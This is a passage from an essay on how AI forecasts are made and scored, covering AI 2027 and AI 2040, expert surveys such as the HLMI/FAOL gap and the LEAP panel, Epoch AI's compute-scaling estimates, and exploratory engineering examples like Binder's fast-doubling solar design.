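| Economic | A valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
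| Political | China has merged its AI projects by mid-2026 | It had not |
| Political | AI becomes much more prominent in a public opinion survey | No rise in that survey |

AI 2027's results are good for such a specific story. Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts of a period when most forecasters underestimated AI progress. An independent review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that in late September AI was three percentage points short of a test score the scenario had predicted for August 2025.

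Capabilities came later than predicted, but revenue came sooner. A forecaster who treated economic viability as one more hurdle after technical feasibility, and lowered the revenue forecast out of caution, would have made it less accurate.

The overall figure depends on the graders' choices. In February, the mean score across individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged by category instead. One measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, scored only 17%. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributed this mostly to the team having lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. The team's graph of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete also contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace in the faulty graph but 104% of the pace in the model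 behind it.

The pace of real events relative to the scenario also doesn't measure calibration. Most of the story's events have no probability attached, so even a perfect match would not show whether the team's confidence was justified. Some of the team's later forecasts can be scored. For example, Brendan Halstead gives a 60% chance that an "automated coder" will exist by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Halstead lowered both figures from the 70% and nearly 90% that the group's model produced, because the model's estimates seemed overconfident.

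### Critics of AI 2027 and the replies

In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal objected that AI 2027's timeline model assumed much of the acceleration it predicted. In some versions of the model, each doubling of the length of tasks AI can handle takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, the sum 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … never exceeds 50 months, so the model predicts that AI will handle infinitely long tasks within about four years, whatever task length it starts from. The team has since conceded much of this, and Lifland and colleagues call it a "huge" weakness that people disagree about the acceleration, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

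They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers at AI companies work twice as fast with AI, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder requires a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If programmers are only 1.2 times as fast, the gain starts at 0.2 and the growth takes 33 months. Kokotajlo finds it reassuring that this method, two others and the pace of AI 2027 all give similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams, since one person chose the inputs to all the estimates, and the group admits that it may have been biased towards its existing views.

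Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and concluded that the technical forecasts had mostly held up but the political and cultural ones mostly had not. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that reason in written steps and training runs costing $100 million. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, neither of which happened to the extent he predicted. Nardo sees the same pattern in AI 2027, where the clearest miss is the prediction that China would merge its AI projects.

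One exception is the 2021 scenario's correct political forecast of sweeping export controls on AI chips. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) also credits AI 2027 with foreseeing something like the US government's fight over Fable 5. Nardo's lists are short and the scoring is informal, but the pattern fits the group's methods. Trends in computing and test scores can be extrapolated for a few years, but there is no similar trend for predicting whether the Chinese government will merge the country's AI companies.

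Nardo adds that the group treats the political response as outside its model. Lifland and colleagues confirmed this in August 2026, when they clarified what their dates mean. Their earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as regulation, but they "hadn't thought much about this", and some of them had been assuming the opposite. They wrote that their forecasts would now be conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible.

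One of the most closely read forecasting groups in AI published dates for more than a year without agreeing on whether the dates described technical feasibility or likelihood. In the invented example of a government AI programme, technical feasibility was 70% and likelihood was about 25%.

The clarification is an improvement, but it leaves readers to estimate the chance of a slowdown themselves. It also makes the forecasts harder to score. If governments step in and the milestone is late, the condition has failed, so the forecast is neither right nor wrong. People would then argue about what counts as a slowdown. For example, it isn't obvious whether the restrictions on Fable 5 should count, since they lasted only weeks.

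In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), the programmer George Hotz objects that many of AI 2027's political predictions were self-fulfilling, because people could make them true by believing them. The scenario had millions of readers, including Vice President Vance, and Hotz suggests that officials began regulating AI partly because the scenario led them to expect it. He offers no evidence of this, but if he is right, some of the correct political predictions count for less. The scenario's influence might also have caused misses, if people acted on its warnings and prevented what it predicted.

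### AI 2040 as a recommendation

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, whose main path, Plan A, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. But the scenario does include a conditional forecast that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had done nothing.

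The group separated feasibility from plausibility more deliberately this time. Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country has to behave believably and may cheat if it has a reason to. The group therefore assumed that the American decision was politically plausible and focused on whether the deal would work once somebody wanted it. Under the deal, the two governments would take control of new chips and trace existing ones. The group estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of the existing chips, that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop, and that a secret project running on the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to become dangerous.

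Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, report that the team gives Plan A or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Few scenario planners have stated so plainly that they don't expect their own scenario to happen. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if such a plan is adopted. Multiplying the team's estimate by the remaining 85% gives a chance of about 4% to 17% that the world both adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

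Other parts of the scenario are extreme forecasts of what would follow from the deal. The economy roughly doubles every year in the mid-2030s, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Hotz objects that a cleverer AI won't make chip factories and cargo ships run faster, which is a claim about physical limits. In a more sympathetic review, *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), Bayesian Investor places the story halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty, and expects the real future to be stranger and harder for people to understand.

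One reader who admired the scenario commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that it should list its political assumptions. By 2028, American leaders would have to believe both that superintelligence is coming and that it can't be separated from relations with China. The reader also asked why a government that believed this wouldn't nationalise the AI companies, and noted that the scenario never considers this option. The "wise America" assumption doesn't answer the question, because a wise government might also choose to nationalise them.

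## Surveys of AI experts on capability and on adoption

Readers of AI 2027 could not tell whether its dates described what was feasible or what was likely. Survey researchers can prevent this confusion by telling respondents exactly what to judge. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Even so, the respondents' answers to two very similar questions gave dates 69 years apart.

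### Two questions about full automation

In October 2023 the team contacted about 18,500 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) responded. Some answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others answered a question about full automation of labour (FAOL), which is reached when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both definitions excluded cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The words "more cheaply" add the same economic element to both questions.

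Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average curve reached 10% and 50% in each of the survey's three rounds.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
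| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2016 round, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), had only 352 respondents, but the gap was already there.

These dates are in a strange order, because FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do any occupation. Anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 should therefore give FAOL at least a 50% chance by then. Few respondents may have contradicted themselves, since different people answered the two questions. But the survey assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

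The forecasts also depended on the format of the question. Half of the respondents gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Answers in the first format implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, compared with 17 years in the second. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally.

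This can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, since both questions came in both formats, but it is a reason not to treat the 69-year figure as precise. In the first format, the FAOL question covered only the next 50 years, to 2073, so any later date for those respondents comes from extending a fitted curve. The 10% dates depend much less on this extrapolation, and they are only ten years apart.

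### Why the dates differ

One explanation is that respondents ignored the instruction and included adoption. Grace and colleagues consider this possible, based on their experience of testing the questions. "Full automation of labour" sounds like a change in the job market, and even specialists read it this way. Sarma and colleagues, in the RAND study that separates capability from deployment, describe FAOL as requiring "economic deployment", which contradicts the question's wording.

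Some of the survey's other answers count against this explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable. The most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs (91), jobs in the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). A person thinking about customers' resistance or licensing laws would probably name a nurse or a judge before a mathematician. These respondents seem to have been thinking about which work is hardest, although AI researchers may overestimate the difficulty of their own jobs.

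Another explanation is that respondents think an occupation is more than its tasks. A hospital doctor, for example, also decides what needs doing and takes responsibility for the result. Respondents might therefore imagine machines that can do every task on a list but still can't hold the job, or they might picture "tasks" as desk work and "occupations" as including physical work. Definitions of HLMI also vary in this respect, so dates from different surveys are not always comparable. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an earlier survey, defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical human.

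The answers may also be incoherent in that they depend on what the question brings to mind. Before answering the FAOL question, people gave dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of one of the hardest occupations to automate. People who got the HLMI question did neither. Support theory predicts that reminding people of obstacles lowers the probability they give. If this is the explanation, neither 2047 nor 2116 reflects a settled belief.

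The HLMI question also asked respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", but the FAOL question did not. Respondents who expected a world war or an economic collapse would have had reason to give a later date for FAOL.

Experiments could distinguish these explanations fairly cheaply.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
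| Respondents include adoption | Show some people a separate question about actual use before they date FAOL | Their FAOL dates are much earlier |
| Occupations are more than tasks | Ask what machines that can do every task would still be unable to do in a job | People name specific things, and agree on some of them |
| Hard cases come to mind | Put the questions about particular jobs before HLMI instead of FAOL | HLMI dates move later and FAOL dates earlier |
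| Respondents expect disruption | Give both questions the same assumption | The gap shrinks |

It would also help to ask the same people both questions, point out any contradiction and see which date they change. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) came close by asking the same people about HLMI and about which occupations were at risk, to see whether those who were cautious about one were also cautious about the other. But a list of occupations at risk doesn't give a date for automating all of them.

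Until someone runs such experiments, we know that wording can move experts' dates by decades, but not why. The gap is not an estimate of how long adoption takes, because the question told respondents to leave adoption out. The answers also date from 2023, although a journal published the study in October 2025 and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described it as the most recent large survey.

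### A panel that asks about each layer

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by asking separate questions about capability, adoption and effects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's panel, LEAP, whose 339 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry answer a new set of questions every month. The institute also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The table shows some of the median expert forecasts from 2025.

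| Layer | Question | Starting point | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 19% | 75% |
| Adoption | US work hours in which people use generative AI | About 4% | 18% |
| Adoption | US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.3% | 20% |
| Adoption | US adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% |
| Effects | Share of US electricity that AI uses | 1% | 7% |

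The experts expected large increases in every layer, but much slower progress than the heads of AI companies predicted. Their forecast for work hours may be too low because the survey gave a starting point of 2%, which the economists behind that figure later revised to about 4%.

LEAP's questions about capability and adoption are not linked. Nobody on the panel forecast work hours conditional on a certain FrontierMath score, so the multiplication rule for conditional probabilities can't be applied to these answers. They show what experts expect for capability and for adoption, but not how much of the adoption forecast depends on the capability forecast.

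Some questions also confused people. Murphy and colleagues dropped one about AI in schools because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways. Another asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute first reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would have given the same answer. The institute corrected its wording after titotal pointed this out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

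*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the dates that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave for AGI in spring 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI that outperforms a very good professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the human's cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median date was 2050.

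The 2050 date is conditional, so the overall probability of AGI by then is only about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. For an overall probability of 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The experts gave conditional probabilities of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so 62.5% falls in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different answers. But it is later than the 2047 date for HLMI, even though this AGI needs no physical skills, can fail at some tasks and can cost more than a person.

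### Scoring the Millennium Prize forecast

One LEAP forecast can already be scored, at least provisionally. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven famous mathematics problems. The 277 experts who responded to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a median probability of 60% for 2040. A quarter gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

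On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that the company's model Claude had helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Two organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed the proof the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

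Two steps remain before LEAP's question formally resolves. The Clay Institute must credibly report a solution, and most of a panel of five mathematicians must agree that AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute won't pay until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. But the question doesn't require anyone to win the prize, and 14 years remain for both steps, so "yes" is very likely.

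If the question resolves "yes", the median expert, who gave 60%, gets a Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, where lower is better. Someone who gave 81% gets 0.04, and someone who gave 30% gets 0.49, about twice the 0.25 for answering 50%. More than half of the panel would therefore do better than if they had answered 50%, and at least a quarter would do much worse.

The panel was less accurate than these scores suggest, because the proof came 14 months after the survey, long before the 2040 deadline. If the median expert thought the chance was the same every year, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 implies only about a 7% chance by November 2026. For the expert who gave 30%, the figure is about 3%. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 also expected slow progress, giving AI a 50% chance of solving such a problem by 2050. But their question required the AI to work without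 further human input, whereas Claude had some.

A single event can't show that anyone is badly calibrated, and scoring forecasts early makes sceptics look worse than they are. A question about whether AI will reach a milestone by 2040 can resolve in 2026 only as "yes". People who doubted that AI would reach other milestones by 2040 may well be right, but their forecasts can't be scored as correct until then.

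The same caution applies to another LEAP forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, experts forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. Within weeks, before the survey had closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

### Errors about capability and errors about use

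Forecasts don't have this bias once their date has passed, because they can then miss in either direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. They were volunteers, mostly early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far more bullish than LEAP's experts. The last column below shows the actual change as a percentage of the change the median forecaster expected, so 100% is a perfect forecast and anything higher is an underestimate.

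| Question | Start | Forecast | Result | Actual change / expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
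| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

Forecasters did fairly well on capability, greatly underestimated revenue, and overestimated public concern. Part of the revenue error came from starting with an outdated revenue figure. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion.

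Several forecasters expected companies to hold back high cybersecurity scores, because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. This was a sensible non-technical condition to consider, but they gave it too much weight, which made the forecast worse. Some made the same argument about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for biological and similar weapons. The median forecast gave this a 30% chance, and OpenAI did raise the rating.

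Forecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks in an older tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), which examined 69 resolved questions. They slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that error was small enough to be chance.

On this record, forecasters have underestimated capability more often than they have overestimated it, and their largest error in 2025 was underestimating revenue. This is some evidence against the view that AI forecasters routinely mistake what is feasible for what people will pay for. They seem to have overestimated the public's reaction, but the evidence for that is a single question.

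Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption, however, because a few companies that use AI heavily can account for much of it. LEAP's questions about work hours and driverless taxis measure use more directly, but nobody can score those forecasts yet, and the earliest taxi forecast is for 2027.

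## Physical limits and engineering estimates in AI forecasts

Experts who forecast AI in 2030 have to judge technology, money and politics together. Engineers can estimate something narrower, how much people could build by then. The most thorough such estimate for AI is Epoch AI's 2024 *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* It covers training, in which a company runs huge amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model after each batch.

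Epoch AI measured the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations it takes. The largest runs in 2024 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the record had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would take 5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶, or about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's training run, which was 10,000 times larger than GPT-2's. Epoch AI concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible by 2030.

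### Four limits on training

They estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP (80% range) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But the researchers expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long, which together reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. The larger run would therefore need 27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

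The supply estimate is based on US data centres growing from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with uses other than AI taking 60 GW. That leaves 30 GW for AI. If the leading company had a third of this and put 80% of its share into one training run, it would have about 8 GW. That is enough for the run, but the estimate ranges from 2 to 45 GW.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP) would take 16 million H100s working for six months at 40% of their top speed. Since one company might get only a fifth of the world's chips, the global supply would have to be close to 100 million H100s or their equivalent. Epoch AI's median projection was that manufacturers could supply enough chips for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The main bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one chip.

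The data limit uses a rule of thumb that a model should see about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each parameter takes about six operations per token. With D tokens, the size of the run is therefore:

6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3D²

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is less than half the target. Adding the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens from images and video raises this to 2.4 × 10²⁹. The range is very wide, partly because nobody knows how many text tokens an image is equivalent to, and Epoch AI's estimates run from 2 to 290.

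Communication delay limits the number of updates in a training run because all the chips have to share their results before the next batch. Suppose a company trained one model in data centres across the United States, connected by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each update needs two trips, so 300 days would allow about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per update, the formula gives 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times the target. Delays between chips in the same building also set a limit, but it is also far above the target.

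Only the last of these constraints is close to a strict physical limit, because engineers cannot make light travel faster through glass. The others depend on how quickly people build power stations and factories.

The constraints also have to be met at the same time, and they aren't independent. Epoch AI's simulation assumes that some of the limits rise together, because investors who pay for more chips will probably pay for more power too, but the researchers had to guess how strongly the limits are linked.

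### Where economics and politics come in

Epoch AI's study did not cover investment decisions. The chips and buildings for the training run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI argued only that someone might plausibly pay. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so a company that expected AI to replace even a fraction of them could justify spending trillions.

The engineering estimates already included economic and political assumptions, however. The growth rate for data centres came from utilities' and banks' forecasts of actual demand, which may be well below what people could build if they tried. The leading company's share of power depends on competition, and the length of a training run depends on how soon better methods would make it obsolete. New transmission lines take about ten years, partly because of political opposition.

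The researchers also considered a company that paid for its own power stations. By 2030, power for a training run would add about 40% to the cost of the chips, which such a company could afford. They thought going beyond about 100 GW would take unprecedented effort. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* objects to a forecast that leading models would need 100 GW by 2030, on the grounds that a typical power station supplies about 1 GW. This is a good reason to doubt the date, but it isn't a physical limit, since the United States added a net 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010.

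Epoch AI's result is a cautious estimate of technical feasibility. It rebuts the claim that training runs must stop growing before 2030 because the world will run out of power or chips. It doesn't give the probability that anyone will train a model of the size estimated to be feasible, and the estimate could still be right if nobody does.

### The estimates against 2026 data

Sales of AI computing power have so far grown at a rate in the upper half of the range that Epoch AI expected. Epoch AI assumed that factories would make 30% to 100% more chips each year and that new chips would get 44% faster annually, so the computing power sold would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the actual growth since 2024 at 2.5-fold a year. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world had the equivalent of more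 than 15 million H100s in January 2026. If this total also grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in early 2028.

The study was also right about the bottleneck. Packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Epoch AI found that four chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. With so little left to bid away from other customers, they can't expand much until manufacturers build more capacity.

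No single data centre now under construction could power the 2030 run. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest operating site at 1,037 MW and the largest planned one, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in 2028. These figures leave out cooling and other overheads, which the 2024 study included. Adding a typical 20% for overheads brings the Wisconsin site to about 2.7 GW, less than half of the 6 GW required. A company would have to link several sites or build a much larger one, but it still has time, since a gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

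Forecasts have also been wrong about construction times. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI cited Meta's Hyperion data centre as a slow project, expected in late 2029 or 2030. By November 2026, Epoch AI expected Meta to finish it in 2028. But data centre plans do suggest some slowing in the growth of computing capacity. Epoch AI calculated that the largest capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continued from the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s in November 2026, the largest site would have about 6 million by January 2028, but the largest one planned for that date would have 3.7 million.

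Training runs are harder to track, because companies often keep the size of their runs secret. The largest that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would take a 400-fold increase, or about 4.5-fold a year for four years. That is slightly slower than the fivefold annual growth since 2020 but much faster than the growth in chip sales, so the largest run would have to use a rising share of the world's computing power or last longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects run length to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027.

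Companies may also prefer to use their chips for work other than very large training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they have put a lot of computing into experiments on training methods before committing to such runs. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but it wasn't much better than some smaller rivals. Money is also becoming tighter. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that five of the largest technology companies were on course to invest more than their operations brought in. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, still describes the trends as feasible. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips and energy as the most credible reasons the pace might change.

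### The neglected half of the argument

We can't infer what a model could do from the size of its training run. Forecasts such as Biological Anchors therefore also estimate how much computing AGI would need. Some writers also predict what AGI would build. For example, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expects automated research to lead, within a year or two, to near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology.

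Denain and Ho object to the way people argue for such claims in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). The argument has two parts: AI that automates its own research will quickly become far more capable than people, and enough of these AIs could then develop almost anything in a few years. They find the first part plausible and say that researchers have studied it carefully. Hardly anyone has studied the second, which depends on how hard each technology is to develop. They propose a procedure:

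1. Choose a technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onwards.
2. State what the AI can do. This could include how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would need to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

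Denain and Ho argue that few people have estimated how AI would change when particular technologies arrive. Most existing work predicts economic growth, which reveals little about the timing of any one technology. Engineers have designed future technologies in detail, but without saying how AI would change the schedule. Denain and Ho could think of only one public exception, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system.

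Denain and Ho answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. They say a forecaster can start with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If these could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs would fail, smarter ones might still succeed, but the exercise would at least show which abilities success would require.

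The remaining objection is that the future is too uncertain for such estimates to be useful. Denain and Ho reply with examples from exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out whether people could someday build something they cannot yet build.

### Exploratory engineering's successes and failures

In 1903 the Russian teacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. His equation is:

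change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the difference between the two masses is the fuel. Escaping the Earth takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres a second, ignoring air resistance and other losses. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen produces an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket must start about 13 times as heavy as it finishes. With gunpowder, which has an exhaust speed of roughly 1 kilometre a second, it would have to start about 73,000 times as heavy. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder and recommend liquid fuel decades before anyone built a suitable engine.

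Tsiolkovsky published his rocket equation in 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. That rocket was a German V-2, which the Nazi government had paid for as a weapon. Tsiolkovsky could not have used the equation to predict when a rocket would reach space or who would pay for it.

In 1945, the writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed that three satellites could relay radio, television and telephone signals around the world, about 19 years before the first geostationary satellite was launched. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays above the same spot. Its signals can reach about 163 degrees of longitude along the equator. Two satellites would leave a gap, but three cover the full 360 degrees. Clarke was right about the orbit, though he imagined space stations with crews on board.

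Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg made a much larger claim, that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. Their argument combined a self-replicating probe design from the 1980s with a procedure for taking planets apart. The physics may be sound, but the project relies on machines that can copy themselves from raw materials, which nobody has built. The engine Tsiolkovsky relied on did not exist either, but it was much closer to the technology of his time.

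Denain and Ho acknowledge that they selected successful examples and that including failures might make the method look much worse. Eric Drexler's molecular nanotechnology is an obvious counterexample. From the 1980s, Drexler argued that people could build "assemblers", tiny machines that make products by positioning molecules one at a time. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that the machines' "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place individual atoms. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers, and that living cells already build things with molecular machinery. Four decades after Drexler first proposed assemblers, nobody has built a general-purpose one.

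Drexler may still be right about the physics, since few people have seriously tried to build an assembler and he was arguing mainly about what is possible. But this makes the method hard to test, because a claim that people could build something with enough effort isn't disproved if they don't build it, however many years pass. Other designs failed because of cost. In the 1970s, the physicist Gerard O'Neill planned space colonies using mostly familiar engineering, but he counted on cheap launches that the Space Shuttle never provided.

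Denain and Ho also say that futurists' general track record "really doesn't look so bad". That seems generous, given that only about 45 of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations had arrived by 2000. They argue more convincingly that exploratory engineers have an easier task because they don't have to name a date. Cotra's claim does have a deadline, so a forecaster testing it has to judge whether something possible will happen within two years, and neither Tsiolkovsky nor Clarke offers an example of doing that.

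### A solar system that doubles in weeks

Binder's design in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* comes closest to what Denain and Ho want. Binder assumes that robots do all the work and asks how fast an energy system could reproduce itself. The answer depends mainly on the energy payback time, which is how long a system takes to generate the energy used to make it. A system with a payback time of T days needs at least about 0.69T days to double.

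Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder's panels are a thin plastic film designed to last one year. Each square metre takes 4.08 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts, so it generates that much energy in 28 hours. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines raises this time to 10.4 days, and the shortest possible doubling time to about a week.

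The factories take energy to build as well. This matters more when growth is fast, because most factories are then new and have had little time to repay their own energy. If *g* is the growth rate per day, Binder's figures give:

154*g*² + 10.4*g* = 1

The solution is about 0.054, which means doubling every 13 days. Allowing for the time to build factories and process materials raises this to 16 days. Across four versions of the design, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even with 12 days of delay at every step in the supply chain.

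Binder identifies the main technical gaps. The solar cells use perovskites, which manufacturers have not yet deployed at scale in this form, and the batteries need a catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Iodine and caesium could also run short after a few doublings of the world's power, unless engineers found other sources or materials.

The result is an upper limit for one industry. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using today's production methods would take about seven months to double, and at least five and a half months even if energy were free. Machine tools and steel would then become the bottleneck. Robots and computer chips may be even harder to produce quickly because they need long supply chains, and Binder admits that their limits are difficult to work out from first principles.

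### Materials, logistics and the biological reply

Sceptics say that even a superintelligence would have to wait for mines, ships and factories, and would have to run experiments because thinking alone can't reveal facts that nobody has measured. George Hotz made a similar complaint about AI 2040. Nanotechnology might do away with long supply chains, but developing it could take years of experiments.

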